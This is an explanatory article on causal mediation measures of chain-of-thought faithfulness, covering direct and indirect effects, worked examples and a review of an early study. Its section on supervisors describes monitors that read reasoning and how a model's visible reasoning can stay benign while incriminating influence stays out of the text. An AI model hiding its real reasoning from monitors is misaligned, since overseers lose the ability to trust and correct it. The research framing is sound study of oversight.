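# Causal mediation definitions of chain-of-thought faithfulness

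## What does it mean to treat written reasoning as a mediator?

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This reasoning looks like an account of how the model reached the answer, and the problem of faithfulness is whether that account is accurate. Causal mediation definitions are one family of proposals for making this testable. They use a method from statistics and epidemiology that divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator, and the part that bypasses it. Here the question is the cause, the written reasoning is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome. Under these definitions, the reasoning is faithful to the extent that the question affects the answer through the written steps.

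### How a model writes reasoning and then an answer

The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), where it means a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to a final output. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the sample problem in the prompt showed only an answer, the model answered 27. When the sample problem included its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after an answer, while these steps come before it. The mediation approach depends on that order because text written after an answer cannot have helped to produce it.

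In 2022, users had to prompt a model to write out its reasoning steps. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training mostly rewards the final result, and shapes the reasoning text only through the text's contribution to that result.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it processes the question and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. It produces the reasoning and the answer in the same way. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgment, accordingly describes the output as a single sequence, which the researcher then splits into reasoning steps and a final answer. When the model produces the answer,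 its input therefore includes both the original question and the reasoning, and the procedure does not require it to work from the reasoning alone.

How much a model needs its written reasoning depends partly on the task. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only when the model writes a token and takes it in again as input. Written text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it, though a short series does not. A current model could surely do the cafeteria sum without writing anything down, so for such an easy question the visible steps may or may not affect the answer.

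### The graph

A causal graph represents variables as points and influences as arrows. For written reasoning, the points are the question, the reasoning and the answer. One arrow runs from the question to the reasoning, because the model writes the reasoning in response to the question, and another runs from the reasoning to the answer. A third may run directly from the question to the answer, because the question is still part of the input when the model writes the answer. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) built a mediation study on this graph in *Making Reasoning Matter*, and *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) starts from the same graph.

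According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), directness is relative to the variables included in the graph, so an arrow that is direct in one graph can pass through an intermediate variable in a more detailed one. The arrow from question to answer stands for a great deal of computation inside the model, and it is direct only in the sense that the influence does not pass through the written text.

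The written reasoning here is the raw text that the model generated on its way to the answer. Some providers show users a summary instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop hedges and reversals or add coherence that the original lacked. Such a summary is not a mediator, because the model did not use it to write the answer.

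An arrow in the general graph marks something the model is able to do, and on a particular task it may behave as if the arrow were missing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguish four patterns:

- In a causal chain, the answer depends on the reasoning alone.
- In a common cause, the instruction shapes the reasoning and the answer separately, with no influence of one on the other.
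- In a full connection, all three arrows are active.
- In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

Isolation is possible because the first variable is the instruction (the task description, worked examples and wording) and the underlying question stays constant, so the model can still be answering the question. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extends the four patterns to reasoning models by adding a "thinking" stage before the explanation, and interprets isolation as the recall of memorised question-and-answer pairs.

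### Intervention, counterfactual and mediator

A medical example makes the three ideas behind the method easier to see. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) imagines a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or alter how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through aspirin. Aspirin intake is the mediator because the drug changes it and it in turn changes the outcome.

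Observation alone will not separate the two routes, because people who took the drug also tend to take more aspirin. An experimenter has to intervene, which means setting a patient's aspirin intake regardless of what their headache would have led them to take, and leaving every other process alone. In the graph, an intervention removes the arrows into the chosen variable and keeps the arrows out of it.

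A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under conditions that did not hold. Pearl's version of the direct effect depends on one, namely whether an untreated patient would have improved on the drug if their aspirin intake had stayed the same. The indirect effect depends on whether the patient would have improved without the drug if they had taken as much aspirin as they would have taken on it.

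This second quantity is hard to measure in people because nobody knows how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug until that patient has taken it, and by then the patient is no longer untreated. Pearl, following the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, treats this as a serious obstacle to estimation. Language models mostly avoid the problem because an experimenter can run two versions of a question on identical copies of the model, save the reasoning from each run, and paste the reasoning from one run into the other. Token selection may be partly random, so a single pair of runs can mislead, but the first run doesn't change the model used in the second.

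Paul and colleagues give an example that fits in a few lines. The question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The reasoning notes that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan the Roman god of fire and the forge, which points to "no". Replace Vulcan with Neptune in the question, and the reasoning notes instead that both are gods of the sea, which points to "yes". Now cross the two:

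- Ask about Vulcan, but supply the Neptune reasoning. The question has not changed, so if the answer moves from "no" to "yes", the change came through the reasoning.
- Ask about Neptune, but supply the Vulcan reasoning. The reasoning has not changed, so if the answer moves from "no" to "yes", the change came by the direct arrow.

A model that relied only on its written steps would change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. A model that ignored them would do the opposite. The formal definitions of the direct and indirect effects quantify these two comparisons. Pairing one question with the reasoning for another produces slightly strange texts, since the Neptune reasoning never mentions the god in the Vulcan question, and a model may respond to the mismatch itself.

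### What the order of the text settles

The direction of causation is often very hard to establish in social science, but in text generation it is known in advance. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, and Bao and colleagues point out that the Transformer's attention mask enforces this left-to-right direction by blocking each position in the text from using later ones. The answer text therefore cannot affect the reasoning text.

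Many people suspect that models settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to suit it. This is possible even though the reasoning comes before the answer in the text, but it has to be drawn as an early leaning towards an answer. The question would produce this leaning inside the model before any reasoning exists, and the leaning would then influence both the reasoning and the answer. Bao and colleagues describe such a model as explaining when it appears to be reasoning. The three-point graph has no separate point for the leaning, so any influence it has on the answer that doesn't pass through the text becomes part of the direct arrow from the question to the answer.

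Suppose the model writes "probably B" in its second line and spends the rest of the chain arguing for B. The early verdict is part of the reasoning text, so if it affects the final answer, that influence counts as mediated, even though a human reader might well call the whole passage a rationalisation.

With the directions of the arrows fixed, few researchers doubt that the question affects the reasoning, but they disagree about how strongly it affects the answer directly compared with through the written text. The balance may differ between models, or between easy and hard questions given to the same model.

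### From faithfulness to something measurable

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses explanations of language-processing models in general, and takes faithfulness to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect what the model did, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

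No one can apply this definition directly, because no one has an independent record of the true reasoning process to compare with the text. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that human judgement can't replace that record, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply correct labels to score a test against. It is also unclear what a model's reasoning process is, or how to compare two of them. Researchers have therefore tested properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. In the erasure test, for example, they delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for measures of degree instead of yes-or-no verdicts, because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

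Mediation analysis measures how much of the question's effect on the answer runs through the written reasoning, as a substitute for asking whether the text reflects the true process. The result is a matter of degree, and no one has to judge whether the reasoning looks right. Paul and colleagues use a similar working definition of faithfulness, which is how reliably the model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer. The word "correct" departs slightly from Jacovi and Goldberg, who wanted tests that work just as well when the model is wrong.

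Other researchers require more than causal mediation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues agree that conclusions must depend causally on the stated reasons, and suggest that an assertion was irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. But they also require the reasons to be sound and to disclose everything relevant. Li and colleagues want evidence that the model's internal activations encode the content of a step and that this encoding contributes to the output. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use mediation as one test among several. That seems right, because an answer can depend entirely on the text in a way the text does not disclose, and a text can accurately report a process that also affects the answer without going through the text.

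### Why supervisors care

Developers want models to write out their reasoning mainly because it improves performance, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that another model can also inspect what is written. Supervisors use such monitors to flag signs of misbehaviour that the final action might not reveal. A monitor that reads the reasoning cannot see influences that reach the answer by the direct arrow, and Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks the visible reasoning could be benign while the incriminating part stays out of the text. Written reasoning can also mislead without any bad intent. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so engineers try to fix the wrong fault. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought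 Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list faithfulness as one of five conditions that monitoring depends on; another is that the model needs the written reasoning for complex work. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning.

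## How are the direct and indirect effects defined and calculated?

The Poseidon example compared whole answers, "yes" or "no". To measure how much of an influence runs through the reasoning, and how much a monitor reading it would miss, researchers need a number for each comparison. The formulas come from medical statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from the effect it has through an intermediate variable, or mediator. They showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common method at the time, can give a biased estimate. Researchers then mostly left the subject alone for nine years. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that they thought such effects had no empirical content, since controlled experiments on people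 could not in general estimate them. In 2001, Pearl gave both effects a general counterfactual definition and called them "natural", because the mediator keeps the value it would naturally take for each individual.

### Four effects

Let x be the original question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let x' be the changed question and c' the reasoning that the model writes for that one. Choose one answer to follow, and write p(x, c) for the probability that the model gives this answer when its input contains question x and reasoning c. Each effect is a difference between two such probabilities:

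- The total effect is p(x', c') − p(x, c). The question changes and the reasoning changes with it.
- The natural direct effect (NDE) is p(x', c) − p(x, c). The question changes, but the reasoning stays as it was for the original question.
- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is p(x, c') − p(x, c). The question stays the same, but the reasoning becomes what the changed question would have produced.
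- The controlled direct effect is p(x', m) − p(x, m), where m is any text that the experimenter chooses and places after both questions.

The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. Similarly, a language model might follow a hint only if its reasoning mentions checking the hint, and write such reasoning only when there is a hint to check. Adding the hint above the reasoning it wrote without the hint would then leave the answer unchanged, but adding it above reasoning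 that mentions the check would change the answer.

When question and reasoning interact, there is a separate controlled direct effect for each value of the mediator, as Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* points out. For written reasoning that means one for every possible text, so a controlled direct effect means little unless the experimenter reports which text was used. There is no controlled indirect effect. Placing two fixed texts after the same question and comparing the answers can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the question acts through the text. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Rockwell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference can be large even when the treatment has no influence on the mediator.

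### Filling the four cells

The total and natural effects need only four probabilities, one for each pairing of a question with a reasoning text. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the answer to follow and keep it the same throughout. In experiments with hints, Zaman and Srivastava follow the answer that the hint recommends.
2. Give the model the original question and save its reasoning, c.
3. Give the model the changed question and save its reasoning, c'.
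4. Build four inputs by placing each reasoning text after each question, and end all four with the same request for a final answer.
5. Read off the probability that the model assigns to the chosen answer in each case, or sample many answers and count.
6. Subtract.

The experimenter must choose where the reasoning ends, because a text that ends "so the answer is B" includes the answer as well as the steps leading to it. The experimenter must also choose which answer option to measure, because an effect may be large for one option and negligible for another. If the probabilities of all the options add up to one, any increase for the hinted option lowers the combined probability of the others.

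In this invented example, x is a multiple-choice question and x' is the same question with a hint that recommends B. Each cell shows the probability that the model answers B.

| | Original reasoning, c | Changed reasoning, c' |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, x | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Changed question, x' | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the natural indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

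The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, which is 0.30 less than the total effect. The difference is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when the question and reasoning change together. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it using all four cells, p(x', c') − p(x, c') − p(x', c) + p(x, c), which here is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30. The hint raises the probability of B by 0.20 when the original reasoning follows it and by 0.50 when the changed reasoning does, and the interaction is the difference between these two increases. Perhaps the changed reasoning contains an argument for B that sways the model only weakly without the hint.

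### Two figures for the mediated share

The share of the hint's effect that passed through the reasoning has two correct values, both calculated from the same four cells, depending on whether the interaction counts as indirect. If the interaction is left out, the share is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%. If it is included, the share is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

Statisticians distinguish two versions of the indirect effect. The "pure" indirect effect comes from changing the reasoning while keeping the original question, and the "total" indirect effect comes from changing the reasoning under the changed question. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes the same two versions of the direct effect, which differ in which reasoning is held fixed while the question changes.

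| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct (the NDE above) | p(x', c) − p(x, c) | 0.20 |
| Total direct | p(x', c') − p(x, c') | 0.50 |
| Pure indirect (the NIE above) | p(x, c') − p(x, c) | 0.30 |
| Total indirect | p(x', c') − p(x', c) | 0.60 |

The pure effect of one kind, direct or indirect, and the total effect of the other always add up to the total effect of the question (0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 and 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80). The two sums differ only in whether the direct or the indirect effect includes the interaction, as De Stavola (2014) observes in *Multiple Mediators*.

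Which figure to use depends on the question. In the 2014 article, Pearl describes the total effect minus the NDE as the part of the response "owed to" mediation, and the NIE as the part "explained by" it. The 75% is what would disappear if the reasoning could not respond to the hint, and the 37.5% is what would remain if the reasoning responded but the model could not see the hint while answering. In Pearl's example, a training programme raises students' exam success rate by 46 percentage points and also leads them to do more homework. About 30% of the gain is owed to the extra homework, but homework alone would explain only 7%, because it helps much more in combination with the programme.

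Papers differ on what they call the natural indirect effect. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the exposure held at its active value, which makes it the total indirect effect. Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE, because the result describes a change in a different direction from the total and direct effects. In the example, the NIE of going from the hinted question to the unhinted one is p(x', c) − p(x', c') = 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60, which is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. Two studies could therefore report indirect effects of 0.30 and 0.60 from identical data, and the simplest protection against confusion is to publish all four cells.

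*A Unification of Mediation and Interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) splits the total effect into four parts by adding a reference value for the mediator. Suppose the reference is a row of dots in place of any reasoning, and that after the dots B has a probability of 0.20 without the hint and 0.25 with it. The first part, the controlled direct effect, is then 0.05. The second part, the reference interaction, is the remaining 0.15 of the NDE of 0.20, and it arises because the hint raises B's probability more alongside the original reasoning than alongside dots. The third part is the interaction of 0.30 from the four cells, which VanderWeele calls the mediated interaction. The fourth is the pure indirect effect, also 0.30, which brings the total to 0.80.

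The interaction is also why definitions of the direct effect disagree. In *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, Ghassami (2026) proves that several of them coincide when the exposure has the same effect at every value of the mediator. Ghassami prefers a definition that draws the mediator at random from its values across the whole population. If c and c' were equally common in that population, the direct effect in the example would be 0.35, halfway between 0.20 and 0.50.

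In an extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. Similarly, a model that chose B only when given both the hint and the changed reasoning would have a mediated share of 0% by one calculation and 100% by the other.

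The sign of an interaction depends on the scale. Pearl notes that ratios could replace differences, though differences are far more common. The hint alone triples the probability of B, and the changed reasoning alone quadruples it. Without an interaction, the two together would multiply it by twelve, but they multiply it by nine. The interaction is therefore negative in ratios, though it was positive in differences, so anyone whose explanation depends on the sign should state the scale.

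### Shares below zero and above 100%

Shellenberger (2024) warns in a set of teaching slides that the proportion of the effect that is mediated can be negative or exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, and that it should not be used on its own as evidence for or against mediation.

Suppose a hint directly lowers the probability of B by 0.20, while the reasoning it prompts raises that probability by 0.30. With no interaction, the total effect is 0.10 and the mediated share is 300%. If the direct effect is instead 0.30 and the indirect effect is −0.20, the total is still 0.10 but the share is −200%. Both shares are correct, and they are large because the two effects mostly cancel, leaving a small total to divide by. When the effects cancel exactly, the total is zero and the share is undefined, even though both effects may be strong.

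Redundancy causes a different difficulty. Suppose the four cells are 0.10 with nothing changed, 0.80 with only the question changed, 0.85 with only the reasoning changed, and 0.90 with both changed. Either change is nearly enough alone, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second can add little. The direct effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.75. They sum to 1.45, but the total effect is only 0.80, so the interaction is −0.65. The mediated share is 94% if the interaction is not counted in the indirect effect and 12.5% if it is. This pattern seems likely whenever a hint is strong and the reasoning written in response argues firmly for the same answer, and a paper that reported only one of these shares would badly mislead its readers.

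### A zero indirect effect can hide complete dependence

The natural indirect effect (NIE) depends on both how much the question changes the reasoning and how much the reasoning changes the answer. If the question doesn't change the reasoning, the NIE is zero, however strongly the reasoning affects the answer.

Suppose a model is given a sum whose correct answer is 9 and a hint that recommends 12, and it writes exactly the same steps as it does without the hint. Then c' and c are the same text, so the NIE is p(x, c) − p(x, c) = 0. Now suppose an experimenter replaces those steps with others that lead to 12, and the probability of 9 falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The answer depends almost entirely on the written reasoning, but mediation analysis of the hint does not detect this dependence because the hint did not change the reasoning.

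If the hint lowers the probability of 9 from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing a word of the reasoning, the whole change of −0.30 is direct and the mediated share is 0%. This doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning, because an NIE measures the effect of one particular change to a question, and a different change to the same question could give a very different result. To learn whether an answer depends on the reasoning text at all, an experimenter has to alter that text, which is why many tests edit or delete reasoning steps without changing the question.

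### Crossed cells in people and in models

Two of the four cells are ordinary runs, in which the model answers a question after the reasoning it wrote for that question. The other two are crossed, meaning that each question is paired with the reasoning written for the other. In studies of people, the crossed cells cause most of the difficulty because no actual patient is ever in one, as the aspirin example showed.

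Medical researchers therefore estimate the crossed cell in the natural direct effect from two groups. They measure how common each level of aspirin intake is among untreated patients, and the recovery rate at each level among treated patients. They then average the recovery rates, weighting each by how common that level is among the untreated. This works only if knowing how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug would not improve a prediction of how the same patient would recover on the drug at a given aspirin dose. Statisticians call this the cross-world assumption because it links what would happen to a patient in two situations that cannot both occur.

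The assumption can fail when the treatment causes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, the drug might upset some patients' stomachs, causing them to avoid aspirin and to absorb less of the drug. Breum and colleagues identify such variables as a source of violations, and add that researchers cannot verify the assumption even by experiment. A trial that gives every patient both treatments in random order doesn't solve the problem. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions, and in 2014 Pearl noted that the required independence may fail even when researchers also randomise the mediator.

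With a language model, an experimenter can run the crossed cells directly, by pairing one version of the question with the reasoning the model wrote for the other. The model computes the probability of each answer from the text it is given, so whatever influenced the writing of the reasoning can affect the answer only through the question or the words of the reasoning, and the experimenter sets both. The method requires a model that accepts supplied text as its own reasoning.

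Breum and colleagues describe "separable" effects, a newer approach to human studies that more closely resembles the language-model case. Researchers imagine splitting a treatment into one component that acts only on the mediator and another that acts only directly on the outcome. If they could build those components, a four-arm trial could test every combination without the cross-world assumption. Such a trial is hypothetical for most drugs, but a language model already has two separate components, which are the question it sees while writing its reasoning and the question it sees while answering. The four cells of the table correspond to the four arms of the trial.

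### Random sampling and averages

So far c has stood for one text, or trace, but a model that samples its tokens at random can write many different traces for the same question. Pearl's formulas handle this by averaging over all the values the mediator might take. Write P(c | x) for the probability that the model writes trace c in response to question x. Then:

- NDE = the sum over all traces of [p(x', c) − p(x, c)] × P(c | x)
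- NIE = the sum over all traces of p(x, c) × [P(c | x') − P(c | x)]

The NDE changes the question used for answering but keeps the trace frequencies from the original question. In the NIE, only the frequencies change. If changing the question doesn't affect those frequencies, every bracketed term in the second formula is zero, so the NIE is zero. This extends the earlier result to random reasoning.

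Nobody can list every possible trace, so an experimenter estimates the sums from a sample. For example, one could draw 50 traces from each question, place each of the 100 traces after each question, and average the 200 resulting probabilities separately for the four pairings of question and trace source.

An estimate of the NIE from a single pair of traces can be far off. Suppose every trace supports either answer A or answer B. The original question produces a trace for B 10% of the time, and the hinted question does so 60% of the time. Under the original question, the model answers B with probability 0.90 after a trace for B and 0.05 after a trace for A. The NIE is (0.90 − 0.05) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.425. An experimenter who drew one trace from each question would never get this value. The two traces would support the same answer in 42% of pairs, giving an indirect effect of zero, and the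 other pairs would give 0.85 or, occasionally, −0.85.

Some studies avoid the randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Zaman and Srivastava do this in their main experiments and average over many questions. Greedy decoding makes each run repeatable, but it covers only one trace per question. If the greedy trace in the example argued for A without the hint and for B with it, the indirect effect would be 0.85, twice the average when the same model samples.

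Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. If a hint's influence through the reasoning raises the probability of an answer by 0.40 on one question and lowers it by 0.40 on another, the average NIE is zero even though the reasoning mattered both times. Zaman and Srivastava found negative indirect effects in one reasoning model, so this could happen in practice. To keep such effects visible, a study can report the spread of effects across questions or average their absolute values. However, sampling error inflates an average of absolute values because random noise around zero no longer cancels out.

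### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

Averaging many traces shows what the model tends to write for the changed question. A stricter counterfactual is what the model would have written in one particular run if the question had been different but all the random draws had been the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that research on language models often blurs this difference. Running a changed system again uses new random draws, so it doesn't show what the original run would have produced.

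The method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to separate a model's computation from its randomness. The model computes a score for every possible next token. The trick adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest sum. This selects tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model assigns. Once the random numbers are fixed, the whole text is determined, so one can change something, keep the same numbers, and see what the model would have written.

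Usually the text already exists and the random numbers used to generate it were not saved. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to sample a set of numbers that could have produced it. At each position, their algorithm first draws a sum of model score and noise for the token that appeared, then draws sums for all the other tokens conditional on their being lower. Subtracting the model's scores from these sums leaves noise consistent with the observed text.

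They tried this on changes to the model itself. They edited the older model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand, then regenerated unrelated sentences that began with words from Wikipedia. Even with the same noise, the new sentences typically differed from the old ones by 10% to 15% in edit distance. Small differences in word choice accumulated quickly, even though the continuations had at most 25 tokens. Reasoning traces are often far longer, and because the noise is assigned by position, one extra word near the start would pair every later word with different noise. Sharing the noise probably does little to keep two long traces similar.

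The answer to a noise-fixed counterfactual also depends on a convention for matching the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two descriptions of a model can predict the same result for every intervention but differ on what would have happened in a given run. In the first worked example, replacing the reasoning under the original question raised the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.40. Depending on how the noise is matched, between 30% and 50% of runs switch into or out of B, and no experiment on the model's outputs would determine the exact share. Ravfogel and colleagues justify Gumbel noise by its simplicity and its long use in the study of human choice.

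The average NDE and NIE do not depend on which noise produced which trace, because their formulas contain only how often each trace appears under each question and how likely the answer is after that trace. Fixed noise is necessary for claims about individual runs, such as that a particular answer would have been different without the hint.

### What stays the same when text is pasted

When an experimenter places the original reasoning after the changed question, the model computes new internal activations, or hidden states, for every word of the reasoning, even though the wording is unchanged. This happens because the hidden states at each word depend on all the text before it, including the question. A neutral phrase such as "so the best option is" may therefore have a different internal representation after a question with a hint than after a plain question.

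The natural direct effect includes any influence of the hint that does not change the reasoning text, even if that influence passes through the hidden states at the reasoning's positions. For example, the model may store information about the hint in those hidden states while reading the pasted reasoning, then use it when answering. To hold the hidden states fixed as well, an experimenter would have to copy them from the original run. This technique, called activation patching, treats the hidden states as the mediator instead of the text.

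## What did the first mediation study of chain-of-thought find?

*Making Reasoning Matter*, the source of the Poseidon example, appears to be the first study to treat written reasoning as a mediator and estimate both the direct and indirect effects of the question. Paul and colleagues also believed it was the first. Vig and colleagues had already used the method on language models in 2020, to find neurons and attention heads that carry gender bias. Bao and colleagues released a closely related study at about the same time as Paul and colleagues. They changed the reasoning while keeping the instruction fixed, then changed the instruction, for instance by adding a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, while keeping the reasoning fixed. But they tested only whether each change affected the answers, and did not divide the question's effect into direct and indirect parts.

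Paul and colleagues published their study in November 2024. Newer models have since replaced the twelve they tested, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the figures are out of date, but later researchers still use the study's measures.

### Changing the questions

The study used 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that each require several facts, 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 175 yes-or-no questions from Causal Understanding. For the two yes-or-no sets, GPT-4 rewrote each question so that the correct answer would change, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. Because models can be sensitive to phrasing, Paul and colleagues varied their instructions to GPT-4, then removed invalid or poor rewrites by hand. For the mathematics problems, they replaced the numbers automatically. Zaman and Srivastava later changed questions only by adding a hint, which leaves the correct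 answer unchanged.

Paul and colleagues prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 with "Let's think step by step" to write reasoning for both versions of each question. They then measured the natural direct and indirect effects as drops in accuracy from the level reached with the original question and original reasoning.

The researchers interpreted a large direct effect as a sign that the model gives more weight to the question than to the reasoning. This interpretation makes sense only if the original answer still counts as correct after the question changes. Under that scoring, a model that ignored the Vulcan reasoning and correctly answered the Neptune question would be marked wrong, and the resulting drop in accuracy would increase the direct effect.

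| Test set | Model | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | NIE (points) | NDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| Causal Understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal Understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48 |

On StrategyQA, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for both models, and on Causal Understanding it was smaller for both. The models differed most on mathematics. When the numbers in a problem changed but the original working stayed the same, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, or three problems, while GPT-4's fell by 30 points. ChatGPT seems to have repeated the original result nearly every time.

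Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated the swapped mathematical steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones, which a monitor could also read. GPT-4's low indirect effect on GSM8K therefore shows only that its answers did not depend on the steps the experimenters had pasted in. The answers may still have depended on the steps GPT-4 wrote itself.

The study's best-known figure is that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. This figure may come from GPT-4's three indirect effects, which average 30.0. If so, it measures lost accuracy rather than changed answers. The true share of changed answers could be higher, because switching between two wrong answers doesn't affect accuracy, and a switch from wrong to right cancels out one from right to wrong.

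### What accuracy does to the effects

Measuring the effect by the share of correct answers is legitimate, but it makes the size of the effect depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model always gives the answer its reasoning supports and is equally accurate on the original and changed questions. With ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA, swapping the reasoning would reduce the share of correct answers from 69.2% to 30.8%, an indirect effect of 38.4 points. With GPT-4's accuracy, the share would fall from 93.5% to 6.5%, an effect of 87 points. The observed effects of 15.3 and 40.0 points are 40% and 46% of these maximums. Paul and colleagues concluded from the larger effect that GPT-4 reasons better over its steps on this task, but its higher accuracy could explain most of the gap. The calculation is rough. For ChatGPT on Causal Understanding, it gives a maximum of 17.6 points, below the reported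 effect of 21.1, perhaps because GPT-4's rewritten questions were easier than the originals.

The same difficulty affects Paul and colleagues' inference that longer reasoning is less faithful. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 65.6 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 21 on problems with six, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 66.9 to 37.5. If models need to write out long calculations to keep track of them, the effect should grow with length instead. But models probably solve fewer of the long problems to begin with, which leaves less accuracy to lose, and a test set of 300 can't contain many problems of each length.

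Neither formula includes the case where the model answers the changed question with the reasoning generated for that question, so the total effect, interaction and mediated share can't be calculated from the results. For GPT-4 on Causal Understanding, the direct and indirect effects sum to 77.1 points, but its accuracy was 72.5%, so it could lose at most 72.5 points. The two effects must therefore overlap by at least 4.6 points.

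### Borrowed reasoning

Paul and colleagues found that smaller models could not reliably write coherent reasoning without worked examples, so they supplied reasoning from GPT-4. They called the resulting fall in accuracy a "controlled indirect effect", which is not a quantity in standard mediation theory. It measures how much the model's answers depend on another model's reasoning. Checking by hand, they judged 94% of GPT-4's reasoning correct for StrategyQA, 82% for GSM8K and 65% for Causal Understanding.

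The size of the effect depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's, while Llama-2-70B's rose from 12.1 with its own to 24.1 with GPT-4's. Results with another model's reasoning are therefore a poor guide to how a model uses its own, and there is no obvious way to correct for the difference.

This weakens the study's conclusions about training. Paul and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, may discourage faithful reasoning. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained this way, had an indirect effect of only 1.4 points on GSM8K, compared with 27.5 for the plain Llama-2-7B. But Stable Vicuna-13B was also trained this way and scored 45.1, and ChatGPT scored 57.8.

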